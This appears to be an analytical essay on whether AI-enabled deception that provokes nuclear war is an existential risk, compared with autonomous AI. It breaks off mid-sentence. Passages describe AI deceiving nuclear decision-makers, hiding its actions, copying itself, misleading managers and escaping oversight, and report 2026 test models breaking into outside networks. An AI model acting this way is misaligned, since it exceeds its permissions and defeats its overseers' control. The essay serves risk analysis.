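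An experiment could test how much harder a deliberate deception is to catch than a chatbot's mistake, and whether checking the sources is enough. One group of planning teams would get a false claim that a chatbot made by mistake and that the original sources contradict. A second group would get the same claim as a planted falsehood that the sources appear to support. A third group would get no false claim.

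Neither kind of evidence would show how a false report affects the chance that a leader uses nuclear weapons. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* lists, among the questions about AI and nuclear war, how often leaders with distorted information would launch when fully informed leaders would not. American data would also be of little use for judging Pakistan, Russia or North Korea, which may have fewer people checking the reports and are less likely to publish their mistakes.

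## Whether a nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe

Forged messages and chatbot errors could change how a nuclear war begins but would hardly change its effects. The chance that such a war is an existential catastrophe, X, therefore depends on how cities burn, how crops respond and what the survivors could rebuild.

The explosions would not come close to killing everyone. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate that a Russian first strike, the most destructive any country could make, would destroy about 65,000 square kilometres, roughly 70% of the area of Portugal. Hunger could kill far more people than the explosions, including many in countries that had no part in the war.

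### From burning cities to failed harvests

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes how this would happen. A nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away. In a city with enough to burn, these fires may merge into a firestorm, which sends up a column of hot smoke. The effects after that depend mostly on how high the smoke rises. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain, can stay for years. Sunlight heats the soot, which makes it rise further, and winds spread it around the world. The soot blocks sunlight, causing a nuclear winter in which the land cools, less rain falls and growing seasons become too short for many crops.

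*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of what could kill everyone, cites famine estimates from Xia and colleagues (2022). Xia's team modelled how six amounts of soot would affect climate, crops and fisheries, then estimated how many people each country could feed after its food stores ran out. The first five rows of the table show wars between India and Pakistan. The last shows a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia, with some attacks on China. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

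| Soot (million tonnes) | Bombs on cities | Power of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 |

News reports often repeat that a war between India and Pakistan could kill 2 billion people. That figure applies only if at least 250 bombs of 100 kilotons all explode over cities. The two countries together have fewer than 400 warheads, and most are probably much less powerful, so the first two rows are closer to what they could do now.

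In the largest war, average temperatures over farmland would fall by almost 15°C, and crops would yield about 90% fewer calories three to four years later. For comparison, the global average temperature in the last ice age was about 5°C lower than today.

The models assume that international food trade stops completely and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops, which is pessimistic. But they also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and assume that each country distributes its food to keep as many people alive as possible, both of which are optimistic. The outcome would depend heavily on political choices. If countries shared food equally, wasted none and gave people all the crops that now feed animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot.

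For humanity's survival, the number of survivors matters more than the number of deaths. The models used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion. In the worst case, about a billion of those people would still have food after two years. More of them would die later because the worst harvests would still be to come, but this outcome is far from extinction.

### The dispute over soot

All these estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that a team led by Reisner, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, predicted that fires would produce and spread less soot, with milder effects. The forum post uses two independent estimates of how much soot reaches the stratosphere for each kiloton exploded over a city. For 100 bombs of Hiroshima's size, the lower estimate gives about 47,000 tonnes and the higher about 3.2 million, nearly 70 times as much.

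*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) argues that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. If severe cooling is likely, a country that destroyed its enemy without suffering retaliation could still starve, which would make a first strike pointless. Ross thinks the laboratories benefit from a policy that keeps the first-strike option open. That is a good reason to examine their assumptions, but it doesn't show that their fire models are wrong. Ross also grants that the scientists who first warned of nuclear winter were not politically neutral.

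Congress asked the National Academies to review the evidence, but their committee did no modelling of its own and did not say which side was right. According to Ross, it found that the studies largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether that much would get there. The fires are one of the least certain parts of the argument. Modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in the Second World War, and nobody knows how well rubble burns or how much rising soot would be washed out by rain.

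The committee also thought that countries at war would be more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the last row of the table. If the amount of soot decreased in proportion to the number of warheads, that war would produce about 70 million tonnes instead of 150 million. A United Nations panel is expected to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war, though Ross expects the disagreements between the two groups of scientists to grow.

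If the laboratories are right, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be a terrible regional disaster but would not cause a global famine, and the chance of it being an existential catastrophe would be close to zero. If it would cause a global famine, as the other side predicts, that chance is higher, but how much higher depends on whether hundreds of millions or billions of deaths could end humanity's prospects.

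### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND, a think tank that helped shape American nuclear strategy during the Cold War, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon). Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. The team then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

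They examined three scenarios: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet with powerful greenhouse gases. They could not rule out extinction by disease, though an AI would still have to find and kill the communities that isolated themselves. Extreme heating could make the Earth uninhabitable, but it was unclear how AI would help cause it.

Of the possible causes of human extinction the team considered, nuclear war was the least promising. The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are not enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. The asteroid comparison is weak support by itself, since a smaller disaster could still be big enough to cause extinction. But the famine models also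 support the team's conclusion, as even their worst case leaves many survivors.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three ways the RAND team thought AI could cause nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, AI could gain unauthorised control of weapons, or it could deceive the people who make those decisions. The deception could be "soft", such as messages that convince leaders a strike is necessary, or "hard", such as false technical data. Someone trying to provoke a war might attempt either kind of deception with existing tools.

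The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The last is necessary because killing most of humanity would not cause extinction, so the AI would have to keep hunting survivors after the power stations had stopped.

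RAND's result is good evidence that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. But a permanent collapse of society would also be an existential catastrophe, and Vermeer says the team was not interested in mere societal collapse.

### Why loss of control is a different argument

The following month the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies such risks and warns the public about them, replied with *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. The group argued that RAND was asking the wrong question by calculating how many people each method could kill, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. For example, the Netherlands had 9 million people in 1940 and surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of them, roughly 0.01%. The group argued that an AI that took power in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length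 of time.

One reader objected that the reply gives no concrete example of how an AI would kill everyone, and that loss of control does not make nuclear weapons any deadlier. The second point is true but misses the argument, which is that an AI in control could keep trying, make people build whatever it needed, and track down those who hid. The lack of a concrete example is a more serious problem, because the reply describes what could follow a takeover in much more detail than how an AI would achieve one.

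Even if the Observatory is entirely right, its argument strengthens only the case about autonomous AI. Someone who starts a war with a forged recording doesn't control what happens afterwards. An apocalyptic sect might have the first of RAND's four capabilities, the wish for extinction, and it might deceive a government for a day. But the weapons would belong to governments that want their own people to survive and would stop firing when they saw fit. If a few million people were still alive in the Southern Hemisphere, the sect would have no way to reach them, and most of its members would probably be dead. Existing AI tools would not kill the survivors on their own either, because they act on a person's instructions and need working power grids and data centres.

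The Observatory also points out that RAND's full report treats disinformation aimed at people with authority over nuclear weapons as a serious risk. The report's only reason for not calling this risk existential is that a single nuclear winter would probably not cause extinction. That supports taking E seriously, but it does not raise X.

### Could civilisation recover?

The best reason to expect recovery is the number and location of the survivors. Vermeer writes that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and the worst case in the famine models leaves hundreds of thousands of times that many alive. Australia would do better than almost anywhere else because wheat, its main crop, might grow about as well as before. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Both countries would keep their universities, machine tools and libraries. In the comments on another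 forum post, *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, its author argues that people would retain the most important survival technologies after a collapse and regain the rest fairly quickly. Most of the soot would be gone after about a decade.

Other comments on the same post are less confident. One warns that refugees could overwhelm New Zealand, and that guards might be unable or unwilling to keep starving people away from its food stores. A country with enough food could also lose the trade that keeps its industry running. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of how New Zealand could feed itself, assumes the country would have no trade, even with Australia. A country that isolated would eventually run short of computer chips, medicines and spare parts. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* plans balanced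 diets from foods that could still be produced after a release of 150 million tonnes of soot, but acknowledges great uncertainty about how far industry, energy and trade would survive.

No global industrial society has ever collapsed, so there is no record of how often one recovers. When earlier civilisations fell, others elsewhere usually kept their knowledge and could trade with the survivors. People rebuilding after a worldwide collapse might have no such neighbours, and earlier generations have already used much of the coal and ore that is easiest to reach. But they would know that electricity and vaccines are possible, and the ruined cities would contain large amounts of refined metal.

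RAND says, in a report quoted by The Sociable, that a smaller and poorer population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the war. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins similarly argue that a world recovering from nuclear war might lack the resources to divert an asteroid.

Natural disasters seem unlikely to wipe out the survivors of a nuclear war before civilisation recovers. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that natural events have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. The total risk would be at most about 0.1% if recovery took 1,000 years, and about 1.1% if it took 10,000. The estimate is based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived, almost all of that time without modern technology, so it should apply reasonably well to people who had lost theirs. The danger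 would be greater if survivors also faced engineered diseases or a second nuclear war.

Permanent collapse therefore seems unlikely, though it is much harder to rule out than immediate extinction. A war between India and Pakistan would be particularly unlikely to cause it, because most of the world's industry would survive.

### How a war could raise other risks

A nuclear war might do more lasting damage through what the survivors do to one another. The most detailed argument for this is a comment on the forum post about tail risk. The commenter agrees that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but argues that asking only about extinction misses most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons. The war could wreck international cooperation. It could lead governments to release biological weapons while destroying the health systems that protect people from them. It could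 also ruin the democracies and leave a dictatorship dominant just as somebody develops very powerful AI, which might let that government make its rule permanent.

The post responds that there has been little research on any of this, asks for evidence about biological weapons, and says it would not be surprising if the chance of such a lock-in this century were below 1 in 100 million. But a lack of research is a reason for uncertainty and cannot justify so low a number, because nobody knows enough about politics after a nuclear war to rule out a dictatorship with such confidence.

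A smaller nuclear war could also start an arms race. In the discussion of the other post, one commenter estimates that if the United States and China spent as large a share of their economies on arms as the superpowers did in the 1950s, and put half of that into nuclear weapons, each could build more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles. RAND's reassuring conclusion about today's 12,000 warheads would not apply to a war fought with arsenals that large. But a war could also frighten governments into disarming, much as the Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Another commenter concludes that a large nuclear war would be unusually likely to change humanity's course, for better or worse. Harmful changes are easier to imagine, since war tends to destroy trust and strengthen armies, though this is a judgment.

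These indirect effects belong in X only if they end in a catastrophe that would not have happened without the war; otherwise, the war is only a risk factor.

### The range of values for X

Informed estimates of X differ far more than those of any other factor. The lowest comes from the forum post about tail risk, which puts the chance of a global food shortage at 4.22% if anyone uses a nuclear weapon in war, and the chance that such a shortage causes extinction at one in a million. The product is about 4 in 100 million. The post derives the one in a million from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. As one commenter objected, that lifespan reflects how long species last in general, not how likely they are to survive losing most of their food.

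A very low estimate also depends on the model behind it being right. If there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true probability is 1%, the best estimate is at least 0.01%, thousands of times higher than the post's figure.

The post also cites superforecasters, who put the yearly chance of extinction through nuclear war at about 3.6 in a million. Dividing this by the post's 1.31% yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon gives an X of about 0.03%. This is rough because the two forecasts come from different groups.

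The highest figures come from two models by Denkenberger, in which a full-scale nuclear war reduces the value of humanity's long-term future by 7% or 24%. A commenter on the other post cites both figures but thinks they are too high. The figures also measure something slightly different, because a 7% loss could mean a 7% chance of losing everything or a future that is certain to be somewhat worse.

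The last column of the table gives R for each figure, using the earlier guesses of 0.3 successful deceptions a decade and a 0.5% chance that each deception leads to nuclear war.

| Estimate | What it covers | X | R per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Extinction after any use of nuclear weapons | 0.000004% | 1 in 16 billion |
| Superforecasters | Extinction after any use of nuclear weapons | 0.03% | 1 in 2.4 million |
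| Denkenberger's lower model | Lost long-term value after a full-scale war | 7% | 1 in 9,500 |
| Denkenberger's higher model | Lost long-term value after a full-scale war | 24% | 1 in 2,800 |

A reasonable guess is that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia would have a 0.1% to 5% chance of being an existential catastrophe, mostly because of its indirect effects. For a war between India and Pakistan, the chance is perhaps 0.01% to 0.1%. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins warn that all such estimates involve some guesswork, since there has been no similar extinction to learn from.

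The highest value of X in the table is nearly six million times the lowest. The ranges guessed earlier for the other three factors (one to three attempts a decade, a 5% to 30% chance of success and a 0.1% to 1% chance of nuclear war) together change R by a factor of at most 180. Two people could therefore agree about deepfakes, hackers and nuclear command but disagree about whether provocation threatens humanity's survival, because one expects the survivors to rebuild and the other expects them to end up under a permanent dictatorship.

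## How the risk compares with that from autonomous general AI

The best-known estimates of existential risk from AI concern systems that escape human control, not wars that people use AI to provoke. Nobody has built a system that could take control from humanity, whereas anyone can already buy the tools someone would use to provoke a war. But the argument about provocation is weakest in explaining why the disaster would be permanent, and the argument about autonomous AI is stronger on that point.

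### The argument about autonomous AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what more power would let them do. They need not be good at everything, but would otherwise fit the definition of autonomous general AI if people lost control of them.

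The argument applies even to AI that doesn't hate people, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and influence, and very hard to reach once the system is switched off. A system whose goal is to maximise a company's profits might therefore copy itself to other machines or mislead its managers, unless its developers had managed to train such behaviour out of it.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. All the premises cover the period up to 2070.

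| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
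| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. Progress since then, including the agents now on sale, has made the first two premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. If both were certain and the other four probabilities stayed the same, the total would be 9.9%. Faster progress also leaves less time to learn how to build safe versions, which is a reason to raise the third probability.

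The remaining premises rest on judgments that nobody can yet test. Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt them. Companies that released a dangerous system would face lawsuits and lose customers, and testing should reveal many faults before release. A first disaster might also lead to recalls or even worldwide bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power. Using low and high values for every premise gives a total probability of between about 1% and about 40%, so 10% is a reasonable summary of one person's uncertainty.

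### Why a hostile system differs from a war

The Existential Risk Observatory argued in its reply to RAND that a hostile AI system, unlike a nuclear war, could keep acting against the survivors. Carlsmith similarly contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the effort. The system would still need the capabilities RAND listed.

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for his last two premises gives a 38% chance that a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI becomes an existential catastrophe. The equivalent step in the argument about provocation is X, which is perhaps 0.1% to 5% for a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. That war would do far more than a trillion dollars of damage, but Carlsmith thinks the AI disaster is far more likely to become permanent because its cause would still be active.

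This is an argument about what such a system would do if it were capable enough. Carlsmith doesn't think it would automatically succeed. Stealing computing power would require getting past the security in place by then, and factories would be hard to build in secret. People might also have other AI systems helping them.

### Arguments that start from existing tools

Some researchers think that focusing on autonomous AI leads people to overlook dangers from existing AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mapped how such dangers might arise. One side of their map lists things that AI is already changing, including cybersecurity, the spread of information and the balance of power between states. The other side lists the main sources of existential risk: nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change, natural disasters and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want. Arrows between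 the two sides represent causal links.

The map's route to nuclear war begins with two nuclear states racing to develop AI. The rivalry becomes military, and a first strike becomes more likely. Better cyber-espionage might add to the danger by giving one side an intelligence advantage. Nobody on this route is trying to make others fight. Deliberate misuse plays a larger part elsewhere on the map, in the design of new pathogens and in disinformation campaigns that divide the public. The map therefore gives more support to the claim that AI has dangerous structural effects than to the claim that someone could use it to provoke a war.

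Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their map as a hypothesis that these routes exist. They give no probability for any arrow, and they largely leave out ways AI could reduce the same risks. Even if every link in a route is real, the route can add very little risk. Suppose AI makes an arms race 10 percentage points more likely, an arms race makes nuclear war 1 percentage point more likely, and 1% of nuclear wars are existential catastrophes. The route then adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of existential catastrophe.

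*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. None of these harms would be enough alone, but they become dangerous when they interact. For example, a public that no longer trusts any news might ignore its government's instructions in an emergency.

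Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into two blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate.

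A forged message that starts a war could take the place of the cyberattack in this story. If Kasirzadeh is right, the same war would do more lasting harm in 2040 than today, because the world would be less able to recover. X would then rise over time even if nuclear arsenals stayed the same.

But the scenario gets its result by assuming that nearly everything goes wrong and that repairs never keep up. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past collapses of civilisations were neither extinctions nor permanent, and replies that today's world is much more closely connected, as Covid-19 showed by disrupting economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent, since economies recovered and international research produced vaccines within a year. Kasirzadeh gives no probabilities and proposes computer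 simulations to test the idea.

Arguably, AI also doesn't need goals of its own to bring about a takeover, because people can supply them. A system might beat every expert at hacking, persuasion and strategy but do nothing without instructions. A small group could decide whom to attack and when to hide, then have the system take over infrastructure and remove the group's rivals. The rest of humanity would lose control of its future as surely as if the AI had acted alone. This might happen sooner than a takeover by autonomous AI, because it requires less of the AI.

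That argument also shows that a route exists, and that a system need not be autonomous to cause a permanent loss of control. But it offers little support for the claim that provocation is dangerous. The group in the example must keep directing the system until nobody can challenge it, whereas a provoker loses control of events as soon as the governments start fighting. The group would also need a large lead over everyone else, which tools that anyone can buy don't provide, because governments and rival groups can buy them too.

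### What the published estimates measure

For many years, comparisons usually started from Ord's 2020 estimates, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, a hundredfold difference. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) points out that the AI figure assumes a serious effort to prevent the catastrophe. Both estimates predate today's AI tools, so neither can account for their effect on the risk of war.

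The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament held from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters estimated many risks, exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

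The superforecasters' answers for 2100 also support the distinction between a war and a hostile system. They thought nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity (4% against 2.13%), but AI more likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures suggests that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 18% of AI catastrophes. These ratios are rough because they divide one median by another. The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for nuclear weapons, 8% for catastrophe and 0.55% for extinction, which imply a ratio of about 7%.

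Forecasts from 2022 may understate the danger from AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters also said that their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI would more than quadruple if very advanced AI arrived by 2070.

The experts may lean the other way. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the most worried. Carlsmith admits to a similar problem, having discussed AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

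AI researchers have given higher estimates in surveys than the superforecasters did. In a large survey by AI Impacts, the median machine-learning researcher seemed to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5% to 10%. McAleese cites two older surveys, one with an average estimate of 18% for an existential catastrophe and another with a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. An "extremely bad" outcome could include a disaster that humanity survives and recovers from, so even these two surveys did not measure the same thing.

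The most recent prominent estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI act as people intend. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade at over 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. People in his job see evidence that outsiders don't, but the job also attracts mainly people who take the danger seriously. Hubinger did not give a calculation that others could check.

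| Source | Period | Outcome | From AI | From nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Next 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 10% | 0.1% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | To 2070 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 5%, later over 10% | Not estimated |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | To 2100 | Extinction | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Next 10 years | Extinction | Over 10% | Not estimated |

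The period an estimate covers matters as much as its percentage. McAleese uses Bostrom's distinction between risks that build up every year and risks that come mostly with a single transition. The risk of nuclear war builds up because every year brings a new chance of it. The risk from autonomous AI may come mainly in the years when people first build it. Provocation therefore looks more important over a longer period. If Hubinger is right about the next ten years, the risk from autonomous AI should be compared with the risk from provocation over ten years rather than a hundred.

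The way researchers ask the question can matter even more. In a related survey of the public, switching from percentages to odds such as "1 in 1,000" lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. Experts who have thought about these risks for years should be less swayed by the wording, but nobody knows how much less. Some of the gap between published figures may come from how the question was asked.

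### Surveys that mention war and misuse

None of these figures measures the danger from provocation, but a survey of AI safety and governance researchers published in 2021 comes somewhat closer. The researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability of six possible causes. Three involved AI escaping human control. The remaining three were a war that AI had made worse, deliberate misuse, and "other". According to Martin, war, misuse and "other" together had about 40% of the probability, based on the median estimates. "Other" had 20%, leaving about 20% for war and misuse.

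The 20% is a share of the total existential risk from AI, so if AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, war and misuse account for a 2% chance. A war provoked with existing tools would be only part of that 2%, because the options also covered future weapons and wars that nobody had provoked. The researchers were very unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

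Martin ranks war as the biggest threat in this group, but the war in Martin's main scenario involves drone swarms, engineered diseases and weapons more destructive than today's nuclear bombs. All of Martin's scenarios assume transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The ranking is therefore little help in judging what someone could do with existing tools such as a video generator and a coding agent.

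80,000 Hours describes another survey, from 2023, which asked AI researchers how concerned they were about 11 scenarios. Of those who answered this part of the survey, 86% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easy to spread, for example through deepfakes. That was the highest figure for any scenario, and 73% had the same level of concern about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. But the researchers who ran the survey say the answers can't show whether people were concerned about a scenario because it was likely or because it would be disastrous. For example, a deepfake could ruin an election, which would justify concern, without threatening humanity's survival.

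### A worked estimate for a century

The four-step estimate can be used to compare the risk from provocation with these figures. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works. They cover a century and follow the order attempts (A) × success (S) × nuclear war (E) × existential catastrophe (X).

Without AI: 20 × 1% × 1% × 5% = 0.01%

With AI: 100 × 2% × 2% × 5% = 0.2%

In this example, AI makes attempts five times as common and doubles each of the next two chances, so the risk is 20 times as high as it would be without AI. On these assumptions AI accounts for almost all of the risk, but the total is still 1 in 500, a fiftieth of a 10% risk from autonomous AI.

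The example is already fairly pessimistic. Its first three factors give 0.04 provoked nuclear wars in a century, or about a 4% chance of one, whereas the earlier guesses of two attempts a decade, a 15% chance of causing an alert and a 0.5% chance of nuclear war after that give 0.015. The example's total of 0.2% is also twice what Ord estimated in 2020 for nuclear wars of every kind. The total could still be right, because Ord may have been too optimistic and AI may have increased the danger since. But anyone who accepts 0.2% for provocation alone should expect the total risk from nuclear war to be considerably higher than Ord did.

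The last factor is the least certain, so the table varies it while keeping the others the same.

| Chance that the war is an existential catastrophe | Risk without AI | Risk with AI | How many times smaller than 10% (with AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0002% | 0.004% | 2,500 |
| 5% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 50 |
| 20% | 0.04% | 0.8% | 12.5 |
| 100% | 0.2% | 4% | 2.5 |

Even if every provoked nuclear war ended humanity's prospects, the risk in this example would be 4%. For provocation to be as dangerous as a 10% risk from autonomous AI, such wars would have to be much more likely, however severe nuclear winter would be.

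The risk would reach 10% if, for example, provokers made 100 attempts in a century, each with a 10% chance of success, and each success had a 5% chance of causing a nuclear war, which in turn had a 20% chance of being an existential catastrophe. Provokers would then be expected to deceive a nuclear-armed government ten times in the century, and the expected number of nuclear wars from this cause alone would be 0.5. The tournament's experts estimated an 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 from all causes together. The 20% would also be hard to defend, since some of the most likely targets are India and Pakistan, whose arsenals are much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

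People who disagree greatly about the size of both risks can still agree that autonomous AI is the larger one. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.38% from AI and only 0.074% from nuclear weapons. If deception accounts for a tenth of the nuclear risk, as guessed earlier, provocation has a 0.0074% chance of causing extinction and AI is about 50 times as dangerous. Ord's figures, treated the same way, make AI 1,000 times as dangerous. The two risks also look close if the risk from AI is much lower than 10%, since 0.2% for provocation is more than half of the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI, but this comparison mixes a low estimate of one danger with a high estimate of the other.

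Multiplying averages can make the risk from provocation look too small. Carlsmith warns that people who estimate the probability of each premise separately often treat the premises as less connected than they are. In a tense decade, for example, leaders are more likely both to believe a forgery and to go to war over it. Suppose both chances are 1% in calm decades and 3% in tense ones, and the two kinds of decade are equally common. Each chance averages 2%, as in the earlier example, but their product averages 0.05%, while multiplying the averages gives 0.04%. This correction raises the risk with AI to 0.25%, which doesn't close a 50-fold gap.

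### How each danger could change the other

A provoked war could also make a catastrophe from autonomous AI more likely. McAleese argues that worse relations between great powers would make it harder to cooperate on safety and increase competition over technology. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include a similar route on their map, in which an arms race leads developers to neglect safety until somebody builds a system that can do serious damage.

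This effect might be nearly as large as the direct one, because it doesn't require anyone to use a nuclear weapon. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that people would fail to contain power-seeking AI after a trillion-dollar disaster. Containing it might take a worldwide agreement to switch off certain systems, and two governments that had just fought each other would struggle to reach one. If their hostility raised the chance of failure to 50%, Carlsmith's original total would rise from 5.1% to 6.4%. If there were a 10% chance of a provoked crisis doing this before 2070 (another invented number), provocation would add about 0.13 percentage points to the risk from autonomous AI. The direct risk in the worked example was 0.2% over a whole century.

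However, most wars with this effect would not need a forger to start them. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, and ordinary disputes could account for nearly all of that risk. Provocation would be partly responsible only for the wars it started or made worse.

A war could also slow AI development. A large nuclear war could destroy the huge data centres, electricity supplies and small number of chip factories that advanced AI depends on, and the survivors might be unable to build powerful AI for decades. A smaller war might frighten governments into limiting AI development together, or convince each of them that it must have the best AI before the next war. Nobody has measured which response is more likely.

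Autonomous AI could also provoke a war. Carlsmith lists spreading mistrust, supporting terrorists and using nuclear weapons among the ways an AI system might gain power. Carlsmith also suggests that a system might behave well only because people would catch it if it didn't, and might stop once other events had thrown society into disorder. A war that people started for their own reasons could create that disorder. The two risks can't simply be added together, because a forgery that starts a war and thereby helps AI take control would be counted in both estimates.

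### Laboratory models that entered outside networks

Incidents in 2026 made it harder to distinguish AI tools from autonomous systems. According to Biddle, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during routine internal tests. Engineers had given the models tasks but had not intended them to attack outsiders to complete them.

Biddle compares the tests to the launch of a guided missile that veers off course, and criticises commentators who took the incidents as a sign that computers would soon have bad intentions. The comparison is fair in that people started each test and set the goal, and by that standard the models were tools that malfunctioned. However, they were not existing AI tools in the sense used here, because companies were still testing them internally. The comparison is also incomplete, because breaking into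 a network means finding a weakness and exploiting it, whereas a missile that veers off course isn't looking for another way to complete its task.

That behaviour is part of what worries Carlsmith, who uses the term "warning shots" for failures that show how unreliable current training methods are, such as early systems gaining unauthorised access to resources or escaping from closed test environments. The incidents are some evidence for the third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look useful. They are much weaker evidence for the fifth, because breaking into a company's network is very far from disempowering humanity, and the companies found out what had happened.

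Warnings like these could help people correct the problem in time, but Carlsmith doubts they will be enough. Training a model not to misbehave may only teach it not to get caught, so fewer incidents could mean either that the models are safer or that they are better at hiding misbehavior. Competition may also push companies to release systems they know to be unreliable.

The incidents also matter for the risk of war, because a defence ministry that found such a model in its network during a crisis might blame a rival. The four-step estimate leaves out this kind of accident. Carlsmith's estimate probably does too, because the war would come from one government's mistake about another, not from an AI system gaining power.

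## Which risk deserves more effort

Autonomous AI is probably the larger danger, perhaps 50 times larger, but that doesn't settle where the next $10 million should go. A donor or government should care about how much risk the extra money removes, and a small risk that few people work on may be cheaper to reduce than a large one that already has plenty of money. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* compares problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability, along with how well a person's skills fit the work. In numerical form, the first three multiply:

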